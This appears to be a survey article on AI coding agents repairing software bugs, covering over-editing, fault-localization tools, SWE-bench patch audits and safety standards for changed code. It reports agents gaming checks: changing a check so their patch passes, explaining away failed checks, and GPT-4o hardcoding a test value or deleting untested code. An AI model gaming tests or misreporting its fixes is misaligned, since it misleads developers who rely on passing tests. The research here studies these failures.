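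*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps supervised training but penalizes the model more for failing to copy working code than for other mistakes. It compares each faulty program with its fixed version and doubles the training weight of the tokens they share. This requires pairs of faulty and fixed programs but no tests, whereas PRepair requires correct programs and tests.

The Defects4J bug Cli-28 shows the intended effect of PAFT. A loop over command-line options uses `break` instead of `continue`, so it stops at the first option it should skip. The original DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the condition and moved another statement, and its patch failed the tests. After ordinary supervised training, the model fixed the loop but added an unnecessary check for empty values. After PAFT, it changed only `break` to `continue`.

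Across Defects4J, PAFT raised the same model's pass rate from 5.8% to 10.1% and shortened its average edit from 142.9 to 80.7 characters. Ordinary supervised training gave 6.1% and 93.5 characters. The average edit lengths cover only the bugs each version repaired, so they don't compare exactly the same repairs. PAFT also changed the training in other ways, but adding the extra weight to an otherwise identical setup raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and shortened the average edit from 111.2 to 80.7 characters.

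PAFT's results suggest that supervised training can generalize, since Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 repairs to programming exercises but tested on Java projects. The supervised model in the Singapore study had learned to reverse only 14 kinds of planted bug, which may be why it failed on others. No study has compared PAFT and PRepair on the same model and bugs. All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

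### When a larger edit is justified

Some large edits are reasonable repairs that differ from the known fix. Zhu and colleagues had one person review 100 passing repairs with a high excess. The reviewer judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear. A high excess is therefore a fairly good sign of over-editing, but not a conclusive one.

Extra code can also deal with a problem that the tests don't cover. Suppose a model fixes the dose program by changing line 4 to `if field:`. The program now handles "2.5;3.5" correctly but still crashes on empty input. Adding two lines that report empty input clearly would lower the model's edit precision from 1 to 0.33, although many programmers would welcome them. Others would rather the model mention the problem and let them decide, since every extra line takes time to review.

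The tests that agents add are often useful too. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. Counting added tests as over-editing would penalize agents for something many projects ask of their developers.

A patch can also be too small. In the *MIRAGE-Bench* example, the agent added a special case for category 0, although the function ignored the user's selection entirely. *OmniCode* lists similar partial fixes, such as a patch that corrects JSON output but leaves the same fault in the XML output.

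## What helps a model find the right place?

A model finds a bug more often when it can see how the program fails. This evidence can come from a failing test, a record of the program's values during a run, or an experiment on a suspected cause. In a comparison of five models, *SHERLOC* reports that agents spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, locating the fault before their first patch. Most of the aids below were developed on older or smaller models, and some stop helping with the strongest models of 2026.

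### Running the code

An agent can run a failing test or write a short script that reproduces the failure. The output shows that something went wrong but often not where. In those cases, a debugger can often show where the bug is.

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research project, gave agents access to pdb, Python's standard debugger. In one example, a script crashes because it looks up a price column that doesn't exist in a downloaded table. The agent pauses the script at that line, prints the column names and finds that the column is called `prix`. That name appears only in the data, so the agent could not have found it by reading the code.

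The researchers then tested agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and averaged the success rates over three runs:

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

These gains probably overstate the value of a debugger. The agents without one could view files, edit them and run the project's tests, but they couldn't run their own code, so part of the improvement may come just from being able to do so. The agents could also read the tests, which SWE-bench normally hides.

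Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, made a cleaner comparison, because even their basic agent had a command line. They added either pdb or a debugger of their own that reports on a whole function call at once: its inputs, the lines it ran, the values each line changed, and the result. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

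| Agent's tools | Resolved (SWE-bench Verified) | Patch covers the right lines | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line and file editing | 55.0% | 47.0% | $1.02 |
| The same, plus pdb | 55.8% | 46.4% | $1.62 |
| The same, plus the function-level debugger | 63.8% | 51.2% | $1.28 |

The standard debugger, pdb, hardly helped because the agent had to issue a separate command for every small step. The agent tried pdb on 191 tasks and gave up on debugging in 53% of them. In one task, astropy-12907, a function wrongly reported that independent parts of a model depended on each other. The agent made 29 pdb calls without clear progress. The function-level view shows correct data entering a helper function, `_cstack`, and a corrupted matrix coming out. It then shows the line that fills part of the matrix with ones instead of the real values.

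### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

A record of one failing run contains many values, most of them harmless. The tool in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* narrows them down by comparing failing runs with passing ones. In a small function that should return the middle of three numbers, for example, a passing test and a failing test both reach line 6, which returns `y`. In the passing run `x` equals `y`, while in the failing run `y` is smaller than `x`. A list of suspicious lines would contain only "line 6", but the comparison also gives the condition under which that line is wrong.

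The tool adds a diagnosis, an ordered list of such observations, to the bug report. On SWE-bench Lite, five agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved an average of 70.9% of the tasks with the diagnosis and 48.5% without it. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the figures were 56.1% and 31.2%. Diagnoses taken from a different bug gave no measurable benefit. Shuffling the observations, or reducing them to only their locations, removed most of the gain, so the content and order of the observations matter as well as the locations.

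The main limitation is that the researchers derived the diagnoses from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent normally can't see. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about the expected behaviour. Access to the tests can't account for all of the gain, because the agent that already ran them gained the most. Someone using the tool on a new bug would first need a test that reproduces the bug. The median diagnosis also takes 40 minutes of computing time.

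### Turning reasoning into checks

Coverage scores can't distinguish between lines that every test executes. In the probability function that adds the largest input instead of subtracting it, two of the four tests fail, so every line that all four run gets the same Ochiai score of 2 / √(2 × 4) = 0.71.

SemLoc, the tool by Yang and colleagues, compares values instead. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads the function, the tests and the error messages. It lists suspicious lines and writes down properties that should hold, each as a true-or-false expression tied to a place in the code.
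2. SemLoc inserts these expressions as checks that record a violation without stopping the program.
3. It runs the tests and scores each check with the Ochiai formula, counting tests that violate the check instead of tests that execute a line.
4. The model writes small patches at suspicious places, and SemLoc reruns the tests to see whether any patch makes them all pass.

For the probability function, the checks and their scores are:

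| Check | Tests that violate it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The input is not empty | None | 0 |
| `m` is the largest input | None | 0 |
| No number is positive after the shift | All four | 0.71 |
| Every result lies between 0 and 1 | The two failing tests | 1 |

The highest-scoring check describes a symptom. The check that describes the cause scores lower because the shift is also wrong in the passing tests, where it doesn't affect the result. The patches in step 4 show that the shift is the cause, since patching the returned value fixes neither failing test, but changing the plus sign to a minus makes all four tests pass.

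In 185 of Yang and colleagues' 809 bugs, the faulty line was tied with at least half of the lines the tests covered. Ochiai coverage scores ranked the faulty line first in 2.2% of these programs, while the violated checks alone did so in 40.9%. Individual checks are still far from reliable, since about half of those that failing tests violated were wrong even for the repaired program.

Across all 809 bugs, SemLoc ranked the faulty line first 81.4% of the time, no better than the 82.0% from asking a model one question with the same inputs. But SemLoc better identifies which answers to trust. A patch confirmed 68.4% of its first answers, and 93.6% of those were correct. In the single-question test, answers that models gave with at least 90% confidence were correct 84.1% of the time. SemLoc used two to three times as many tokens as the single question.

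A patch can make every test pass and still be in the wrong place. When the model's first choice of location was wrong, a patch there passed every test in 19.9% of cases, compared with 76.9% when the choice was right.

Other tools combine models with program analysis in different ways:

- **Removing irrelevant code.** *CausalRepair* (2026) uses slicing, which keeps only the statements connected to a chosen value or failure, to show the model how the failure spread through the code. Less code doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Daxerer and colleagues cite a result in which SieveFL discarded 79% of the candidate methods and Top-1 accuracy stayed the same.
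- **Removing misleading evidence.** Mutation-based localization can flag correct lines, because changes to them may also affect a failing test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FLIMs*, trained models to recognize such changes and reduce their influence. Their tool ranked 96 of 395 Defects4J faults first, compared with an average of 52 for the competing methods. It still missed about three-quarters of the faults on its first guess.

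### Stating a cause and testing it

An agent can also test its own explanation before it edits anything. The dose program shows how this works.

**Reproduce.** The agent runs `mean_dose("2.5;3.5")` and sees the division by zero.

The model writes down several possible causes and predicts the result each would produce on inputs it hasn't tried. The correct answers for the two inputs below are 2.25 and 3.0, assuming users may put a space after a semicolon.

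| Possible cause | Prediction for "2;2.5" | Prediction for "2; 4" |
|---|---|---|
| `mean_dose` mishandles an empty list, and nothing else is wrong | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Line 4 rejects numbers with a decimal point | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Line 4 rejects any field that isn't made up entirely of digits | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the check, the program returns 2.0 for both inputs. The empty list can't be the whole explanation, because with "2;2.5" the list contains a number and the answer is still wrong. The decimal point can't be either, because "2; 4" has none. An agent that had blamed only the decimal point might have changed the program to accept that character and left it discarding " 4".

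The agent fixes the bug by changing line 4 to `if field.strip():`, which skips only empty or blank fields. The three inputs now give 3.0, 2.25 and 3.0, and "2;;4" still gives 3.0.

An agent should write down its predictions before running the code, because agents sometimes explain away a failed check or change the check so that their patch passes.

*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes CogniGent, a tool that uses part of this routine. It generates a possible cause of the bug for each piece of suspicious code, then follows the function calls that could support or contradict that cause. A separate agent judges the evidence and ranks the code.

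One example comes from the database HBase. If restoring a table fails, HBase falls back on a safety copy, which it should then delete. A user reported that the copy remained. After a successful rollback, the restore method raises an exception and exits before reaching the call that deletes the copy. Because the call is there, the code looks correct at first. CogniGent ranked this method first, while the agent LocAgent ranked it eighth and a text search ranked it 87th.

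On 591 bug reports, CogniGent improved mean average precision by 23% to 39%. This score is higher when a tool ranks the faulty code nearer the top. The test compared whole systems, so part of the gain may come from CogniGent's search method or the way it manages its notes. Its agents also test causes by reading more code rather than running it, so they could misread the evidence just as they misread the original function.

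A simpler option is to put the routine in the prompt. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes an instruction to name the cause, predict which inputs will fail, check the prediction and only then edit. The researchers also ran an agent with eight sets of instructions for approaching a repair, and it solved 305 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with at least one set. That is an upper limit, since a user wouldn't know which of the eight patches to pick, and it doesn't show how much any one instruction contributed.

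Direct evidence supports telling a model to reproduce the problem first. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents bug reports for code that was already fixed, and they made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to first verify that the problem still existed raised the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone from 65.0% to 80.5%, and raised GPT-5.4 mini's share from 60.5% to 88.5%. The instruction didn't reduce agents' success on ordinary bugs, but it sometimes led them to leave faulty code unrepaired.

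Testing one belief is rarely enough to fix a whole patch. When Wang and colleagues corrected agents' false claims, only 18.7% of the corrections made more tests pass.

### Trying again

In *self-repair*, a model sees the result of a failed attempt and revises its code. Yuan and colleagues summarize an early study from 2023 that argued that poor feedback was the main limit on self-repair. Models were bad at explaining what was wrong with their own code, and repairs improved markedly when a larger model or a human expert wrote the explanation. In their own tests on programming exercises, Yuan and colleagues allowed up to ten edits, and the last few brought almost no improvement.

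Mohsin and colleagues found that feedback was still a problem for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model. They compared several ways of spending extra effort on SWE-bench Verified:

| Procedure | Resolved | Total agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| Repeated checking by the agent of its own patch | 36.8% | 189,371 |
| Four attempts, planned for different locations | 42.0% | 138,424 |
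| Eight attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Up to eight attempts, with each patch compared against the unpatched code | 52.8% | 132,697 |

Self-checking used more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and didn't improve the result. In 78% to 85% of the checking rounds, the agent changed no code. Fresh attempts helped more, but they often returned to the same place. On 270 of the tasks, eight attempts covered only 1.41 different locations on average.

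The most successful procedure runs each reproduction script twice, once with the patch and once without it. A script that passes both times gets no credit, because it doesn't detect the bug. For the dose program, a script that tried only "2;4" would pass with or without the patch, so passing would not be evidence that the patch works. The procedure also varies the locations and the style of repair, so the comparison doesn't show how much running each script twice helped.

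Another experiment measured the effect of better checks alone. Mohsin and colleagues trained the model to write tests that reject incorrect patches, then used the trained model only to check repairs written by the original model. The resolve rate on the 270 tasks rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. The typical test contained no assertions before training and 11 after. Assertions are the statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong, so a test without them could not reject a patch that gave wrong answers.

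### What still helps the strongest models

Showing the model the failure produces the clearest lasting gain. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in Yang and colleagues' study, ranked the faulty line first in 64.5% of programs when it was given only the function. It reached 92.6% when it was also given the tests, the error messages, and a version of the code that labels each variable's successive values. The agents Yao and colleagues tested on web applications, also recent models, improved even more when given a description of the symptom.

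SemLoc's extra steps did little to help GPT-5.5. The patch checks moved the faulty line into first place in 21 runs and out of it in 20. In one of the successful runs, a function crashed on line 5 because a condition on line 2 let a missing value through. GPT-5.5 had picked line 5, but a patch there made four passing tests fail, while a patch to the condition made every test pass. Overall, GPT-5.5's own confidence was about as reliable as SemLoc's confirmation, with 95.6% of its confident answers correct compared with 94.7% of the confirmed ones.

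Daxerer and colleagues tested debugging tools on newer models, using their short puzzle programs with one planted fault each. Agents could run small scripts and step through the program in a debugger. These are the results for the programs rewritten without changing their behaviour:

| Model | Faults found: no tools | Tools optional | Told to use tools | Tokens per run: no tools / optional / told to |
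|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 2,000 / 3,300 / 55,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 5,000 / 38,300 / 73,500 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1,700 / 4,900 / 32,200 |

Telling the agents to use the tools removed more than 60% of the remaining errors for Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, but Sol 6.1 had almost no room to improve. Many of the errors occurred because the rewriting wrapped some conditions in double negations, which are odd but harmless, and the models mistook them for bugs. Running the program shows that such a condition gives the right result.

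When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs and otherwise ran short scripts or read the code. They still kept most of the benefit, so for small programs, being able to run code is probably more important than having a debugger. Daxerer and colleagues caution that this may not hold for large repositories, where the relevant values can be spread over many files.

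The larger gains in real repositories remain untested on the strongest models. Xiang and colleagues' best results came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the cause-chain study used Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest class of models. A stronger agent may work out more of the diagnosis by itself, in which case the tool would help less, but the agent would still need a way to trigger the failure.

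## Do passing tests show that a patch removed the fault?

Passing tests show only that a patch works on the inputs the tests try. Auditors who re-examined patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests judged 8% to about 25% of them wrong, depending on how strictly they checked. Some correct patches also fail the tests.

### How a wrong patch passes

Suppose the dose program has two tests, which check that "2;4" and "2.5;3.5" both give 3.0. The faulty program passes one and crashes on the other. Each of these patches makes both tests pass:

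| Patch | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Return 3.0 whenever the list is empty | "5.5;6.5" gives 3.0 instead of 6.0 |
| Let line 4 accept decimal points | "2; 4" still gives 2.0 instead of 3.0 |
| Delete the check on line 4 | "2;;4" used to give 3.0 and now crashes |

If the second test checked only that the program doesn't crash, returning 0 for an empty list would pass too.

Models write patches for real bugs that pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, studied 200 regression bugs, in which a later change broke something that used to work. In RegressionBug-95, a program wrote part of a timestamp to the wrong position, and the fix was to change 30 to 29 in a formula. GPT-4o replaced the formula with a value that is right only when `nanoSize` is 9, as it was in the test. In RegressionBug-150,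 a method that should find a minimum took a maximum in two places. GPT-4o corrected one of them and deleted the block of code containing the other. The test didn't catch the deletion because that block runs only when a certain file exists, and the test never created the file.

A patch can also silence an error message without fixing its cause. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an example from the mathematics library SymPy, which rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user turned off automatic evaluation, SymPy also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python always treats as true. A tool called CodeStory patched this by skipping the check whenever evaluation is off. This removed the false error, but SymPy would then also accept points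 with imaginary coordinates.

### Plausible and correct patches

A plausible patch passes the available tests, while a correct patch also does what the software is supposed to do. Researchers were studying this difference well before language models could repair code. Early repair tools such as GenProg produced many variants of a faulty program and used tests to decide which ones to keep. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-ran patches that had counted as successes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some failed the tests they were supposed to pass, and others passed but broke functionality. Some of the original test setups had barely checked the output, and one used the patched PHP interpreter to help determine whether that same interpreter passed its tests.

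Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches were equivalent to deleting a feature. In the same year, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues examined 84 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs and judged only 11 correct. Smith and colleagues checked patches against tests they had withheld from the repair tools. Some of the tools' patches failed these tests, as did some patches by novice programmers, so the problem isn't limited to automated repair.

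Ho and colleagues' results show how test feedback can widen the gap between plausible and correct patches. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts at each of 150 Java bugs:

| What GPT-4o received | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Share of plausible patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty method and the failing tests | 35 | 13 | 37.1% |
| The same, plus feedback on failed attempts | 60 | 18 | 30.0% |
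| The same, plus the change that caused the bug | 72 | 29 | 40.3% |

Feedback produced 25 more plausible patches but only five more correct ones. The researchers suggest that the model was fitting its patches to the tests. Information about the cause of the bug added fewer plausible patches (12) but more correct ones (11). The researchers counted a patch as correct if it was equivalent to the developers' patch, so they may have missed some valid alternatives.

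SWE-bench prevents this kind of fitting by hiding its tests, but a wrong patch can still pass if those tests don't cover the inputs on which it fails.

### Six guards instead of one

RegressionBug-101 shows how over-editing can add a new fault that the tests miss. The faulty Java method decodes messages into position records. In one type of message, it reads one byte for the status type, then four for the device's time, then two for the status itself. Some messages end before the status. The developers fixed the bug with a single guard that lets the method read the status only if at least two bytes remain.

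GPT-4o added six guards around four different reads. Three were unnecessary because the bytes they protect are always present. Another was harmful, because it skips the time if fewer than four bytes remain. Suppose a message breaks off with three bytes left after the status type:

1. The guard sees fewer than four bytes and skips the time, but leaves the three bytes in place.
2. The next guard checks whether at least two bytes remain, and three do.
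3. The method reads the first two bytes of the time as if they were the status, and produces a wrong position record.

The developers' version would presumably stop with an error on this message, because it would try to read four bytes when only three are left. GPT-4o's version continues with false data. Every test passes because none contains a message cut off at this point.

Ho and colleagues classified 59 of GPT-4o's failures, taken from its best-performing setup:

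| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 44.1% | A test's name mentions an unclosed input, so the model edits the input code, but the fault is in the output code |
| Weak tests | 23.7% | The model deletes a block of code that no test runs |
| Information missing from the prompt | 20.3% | The fix needs an existing class that the model can't see, so it invents one |
| Over-repair | 11.9% | Six guards instead of one |

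Over-repair was the rarest type, with seven of the 59 cases. But the types overlap, since better tests would also have caught the harmful guard in RegressionBug-101. The researchers drew the sample from four groups of failures, including patches that never passed the tests, so the shares don't describe passing patches alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

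### Audits of SWE-bench patches

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the repository's other tests would catch. Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three repair tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. Counting these as failures lowered the tools' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The failures are solid evidence that the patches were wrong, because the developers' own fix passed every test that counted against them, and the researchers excluded unreliable tests and tests that only check code style.

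The same researchers then looked for errors that no existing test catches. They had GPT-4o mini compare each patch with the reference patch and write tests that one would pass and the other fail. The model found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers reviewed 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches are certainly wrong. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every developer test.

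Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited newer agents in *SWE-ABS*. They took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top entry's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Of the 100 rejected patches the researchers examined, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

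GPT-5's tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict at first because they required details specific to the reference patch. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. If they had instead ignored the new tests for those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches (15.2%) would still have failed.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) checked patches from Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model, against precise mathematical descriptions of what each repair should do. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests violated the description in at least one case.

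The share of wrong patches rises from one audit to the next, but the later audits also used stricter checks, so the rise doesn't show that newer models write worse patches. The choice of check makes a large difference to the share rejected. An earlier test-writing tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues examined, or about 1%.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

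A patch can fix a bug and still be unwelcome in a project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would merge models' patches, which means adding them to the project's code. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers reviewed 265 passing patches from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

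The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human developers' patches. METR adjusted for this strictness and concluded that the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

The share of patches that left the bug in place is smaller than the share the maintainers rejected, because they could also reject a patch for breaking other code or being poorly written. They rejected more of GPT-5's patches for poor code quality than of the Anthropic models' patches. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the result may not hold for models released in 2026.

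### Stronger checks and what they miss

Added tests work best when they target a particular mistake. Yu and colleagues first had GPT-5 write general tests for each task, which exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this only to 198. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the line gets wrong. GPT-5 then wrote subtly wrong patches and tests to reject them, which raised the total to 251.

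Adding tests still leaves some inputs untested. If the model that wrote the patch also writes the tests, it may base them on the same wrong diagnosis. A model that attributed the dose program's fault only to decimal points would test "2.5;3.5" and "2;2.5" but probably not "2; 4".

**Comparing a patch with the reference patch** can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. Wang and colleagues' method found differences in behaviour in 56 of 133 patches, while two general test generators they also tried found none. This comparison of tools isn't quite fair, because the general ones often failed to produce any tests. A programmer with a new bug has no reference patch, but can compare the patched program with the old one on inputs that already worked. For the dose program, this would show that deleting the check on line 4 breaks the handling of "2;;4".

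**Fuzzing** runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It is good at finding crashes, like the one on "2;;4", but without the right answer to compare against, it would miss that the faulty dose program returns 2.0 for "2;2.5". Ma and colleagues supply the right answer by comparing two versions of a function on at least 100,000 inputs. Even that many inputs can miss an error that occurs only in a rare case.

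**A formal proof** can show that code meets its specification on every input. The specification is a logical description of what the code must do. In one task, where Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram, the specification is that the box around the plot must contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

The proof still depends on things it doesn't establish:

- The specification has to describe what users actually want.
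- The functions that the patch calls have to behave as the proof assumes.
- The code in the proof has to match the real patch, because the proof checker works on a separate version written in its own language.

Writing a correct specification is the hardest part. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct one, it resolved 95.1% of the tasks instead of 85.0%. When the model had to write its own specifications, its results didn't improve, and only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. For example, a specification for the dose program might say only that the mean must lie between the smallest and largest dose. The wrong answer of 2.0 for "2;2.5" would satisfy it.

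Part of the gain from a correct specification may come from clearer instructions. The agents that wrote the specifications had seen the reference patch and the hidden tests, although the researchers checked that the specifications didn't reveal the fix.

**Human review** can account for unwritten requirements, but reviewers disagree and make mistakes. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the developers' patches that their own projects had once accepted. In the SymPy example, a reviewer comparing the two patches would also have to read the definitions of two other functions to see why CodeStory's was wrong. A two-line test exposes the mistake by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off and checking that this raises an error.

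### When tests reject a correct patch

Some of the audits may have counted valid repairs as errors because the repairs differed from the reference patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' code.

Wang and colleagues couldn't judge whether 51 of the patches were correct. One was for matplotlib-25311, in which a program crashed when it tried to save a figure attached to a window. CodeStory's patch detaches the figure from its drawing surface, called the canvas, before saving it, so the figure has no canvas when the program loads it again. With the developers' patch, the canvas is still available. The bug report doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas, so either behaviour could be acceptable. If all 51 patches were wrong, the estimated share of wrong patches would rise from 11% to about 31%.

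A similar doubt applies to one of Yu and colleagues' main examples. In django-10973, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. They fail if the password is a number, a case the developers' patch handles. But the task, as the paper summarizes it, only asks for a change in how Django starts the other program. Programmers would disagree about whether the missing conversion is a bug, because some would expect the password to be text already.

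Benchmark tests can also check for things the task never asked for. In sympy-18199, OpenAI found that the developers had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit that found a mismatch between the bug report and the developers' change in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

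METR found far fewer unfair rejections than OpenAI did. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests of 27 tasks, and would have accepted a failed patch in only one task. OpenAI had examined only tasks that its o3 model often failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. METR's measure also leaves out patches that fix the bug but are too poorly written to merge. The true rate of unfair rejection on ordinary tasks is probably between the two results.

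Unfair tests can make a model's resolve rate too low, but they don't make its passing patches any more reliable. The same benchmark can have both unfair tests and weak ones, which let incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers most often named weak tests as the main flaw.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to settle many of these disputes. The researchers audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents, and required a working demonstration of every flaw. To show that a test is too strict, an agent has to write a patch that follows the task description and still fails. To show that a test is too weak, it has to find an input that a passing patch handles incorrectly. Programmers can require the same kind of demonstration for a disputed patch, even without a reference patch.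 For the dose program, the input "2; 4" is enough, because anyone can calculate that the mean is 3.0.

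## When can an AI-written patch be trusted in safety-relevant software?

A team can reasonably accept an AI-written patch after reproducing the failure, testing the supposed cause, and checking the change without relying on the model's explanation. Stopping the reported crash is not enough. In a 2026 test on security vulnerabilities, agents stopped the crash in 83.1% of tasks on average but correctly solved only 45.3%. The test used open-source software, so it is only indirect evidence about code in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

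### Software that can hurt people

Software is safety-relevant if its failure could injure someone. This includes the programs that control a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight surfaces or the dose from an infusion pump. It also includes much of the software behind power grids and hospital networks, because an attacker could injure people by exploiting a bug in it.

In safety-relevant software, a wrong patch can be worse than the original bug. Suppose the dose program ran in an infusion pump. If it crashed on "2.5;3.5", the pump could sound an alarm and a nurse could take over. A patch that made the program return 0 for an empty list would instead let the pump keep running with a wrong number and no alarm.

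### What safety standards require of a change

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. All three require a developer who changes approved software to work out what else the change affects and verify the result again.

The software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) has separate clauses on modification and verification. Under an assessment document from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, developers are expected to trace every change to a change request, justify it with an impact analysis, have it approved, and record the details.

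For aircraft, the US regulator describes one acceptable procedure in FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A developer who modifies previously approved software should:

1. analyse how far the change extends, what it affects and what verification it needs;
2. carry out that verification;
3. summarize the results for the regulator;
4. determine whether any new or modified tools need qualification, which is formal evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose.

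FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds that the analysis should list the problem reports the change is meant to correct. It should also cover requirements, design and code that the change affects, even if nobody edited them.

Those unedited parts matter even for a one-line repair. The correct patch to the dose program replaces the `isdigit` check on line 4 with `if field.strip():`. The old check also happened to reject minus signs, so "2;-3" gave 2.0. The patched program accepts the −3 and returns a mean dose of −0.5. A reviewer who checks only whether decimals now work could easily miss this. An engineer doing an impact analysis would ask which inputs the old line kept out and whether the rest of the pump's software relied on that.

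The standards also cover developers' tools. ISO 26262 has a clause on confidence in software tools. In aviation, the criteria for qualifying a tool depend on how an error in the tool could affect the software, according to the toolmaker AdaCore. Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, discusses qualification for automated tools whose output nobody verifies. On that reading, a model that drafts a patch may not need qualification if engineers verify the patch as fully as they would a colleague's. A model that replaces a required review would be harder to justify.

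The IEC edition (2010), DO-178C (2011) and the FAA's circulars (2017) all predate AI coding agents, but the steps above don't depend on who wrote the change. A clean test run wouldn't satisfy them either. According to a report on licensing nuclear software published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, it is widely accepted that a safety assessment can't be limited to testing the finished code. How people specified, designed and wrote the code matters too. For an AI-written patch, that history includes the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model chose its edit.

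### Repairs to security vulnerabilities

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Each agent received the repository, an input that crashes the program, and the crash report. The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report's stack trace, so an agent couldn't find the fault just by following the trace. They also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, so an agent couldn't reproduce a fix it remembered.

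Besides checking the original crash, the researchers then generated other inputs that trigger the same vulnerability and tested the patch against them. They also ran valid inputs and the project's tests to see whether the program still behaved like a correctly repaired one. A task counted as solved only if the patch passed every check.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Behaves correctly on valid inputs | Solved |
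|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

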